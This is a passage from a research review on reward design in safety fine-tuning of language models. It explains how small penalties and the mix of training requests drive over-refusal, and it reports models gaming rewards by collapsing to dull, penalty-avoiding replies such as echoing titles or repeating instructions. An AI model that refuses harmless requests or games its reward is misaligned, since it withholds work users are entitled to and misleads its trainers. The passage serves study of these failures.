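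A small penalty can also have a large effect. Wang and colleagues tried to make their smallest model look up safety rules less often by deducting 0.1 points for each look-up on a sensitive but harmless request. Within 50 training steps, the model had stopped looking up rules for such requests altogether. GRPO's normalization probably explains this. If all the answers in a group are otherwise equally good and half of them involve a look-up, the 0.1-point difference becomes a normalized score of +1 for the answers without a look-up and −1 for those with one.

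If this is right, a small weight gives little protection when nothing else distinguishes the answers. Developers could leave out the division or penalize look-ups only once they exceed a reasonable rate.

Several small penalties can also add up. Krishnan and Evans (2025), in *RLNVR*, trained a very small Qwen model to write social media posts about news articles. They subtracted 0.1 to 0.3 points for each fault, such as repetition, copying the prompt or lack of variety. The penalties could total 0.85, while the positive rewards were typically between 0.1 and 0.8. The model fell back on echoing simple text, and at one point repeated its instructions instead of writing a post.

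In their first long run, the model had already settled on giving the article's title and a link. All eight answers in each group became identical, so the model stopped improving, as a model that always refuses would.

Krishnan and Evans cut the penalties by 60–75% and recommend keeping the total penalty below half of the typical positive reward. Their figures don't quite support this rule. They give 0.85 as both the harmful total and the corrected total, and 0.85 is more than half of even their highest typical reward. Their model also had no harmful requests to refuse, so the case is only an analogy for safety training. But the failure resembles over-refusal, because the model found a dull reply that avoided most of the penalties.

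A refusal is often short, rarely contains factual errors and can't give away dangerous detail, so penalties for length, inaccuracy or risk fall mainly on answers. A developer who wants to know how a reward treats refusal should add up the penalties that can apply to an answer but not to a refusal, such as the length penalty in Yao and colleagues' first reward.

### The reward and the mix of requests

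Some of these gains clearly came from the reward. Yao and colleagues revised their reward but kept the same training requests, and the share of flagged replies fell by 17 percentage points in the smallest model and 6 in the largest. The 14-point effect of Cai and colleagues' penalty also came from the reward, although the penalty could work only because training included harmless requests that the model might refuse. SEAR's advantage over a reward for the answer alone came from the reward too, since the data were the same.

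In the TARS experiments, Kim and colleagues tried two remedies for the over-refusal that followed training on harmful requests alone. One scored the answers to harmful requests with the general reward model. The other kept the safety score for those answers but added harmless requests, whose answers were scored for helpfulness. Each remedy, and a combination of the two, gave about the same balance between safety and over-refusal. Adding harmless requests also let developers choose from a wider range of balances by changing the proportions of harmful and harmless requests.

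Kim and colleagues then found that including the sensitive OR-Bench requests reduced refusals on XSTest while safety stayed about the same. The scoring rule for harmless requests didn't change, so this gain came from the choice of requests. This result matches the earlier finding that contrast examples work better when they resemble the harmful requests.

For adaptive safe context learning, the effects of the reward and the training requests are harder to separate. Reinforcement learning introduced the new reward together with a large share of OR-Bench requests, and the biggest improvement was on OR-Bench. The reward and requests also weren't enough on their own, since the models' safety was more than ten percentage points lower when Wang and colleagues used them without the imitation stage or the rule look-ups.

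Adding ambiguous requests can make a model worse if the reward favours refusing them. When Yao and colleagues added such requests to training and testing under their first reward, the share of flagged replies from the smallest model rose from 42.6% to 48.1%. The harder test may explain some of that increase. But their ambiguous requests carried a low or moderate risk, and the model earned more points for refusing them, whereas those in TARS were meant to be harmless, and the model earned points for answering helpfully.
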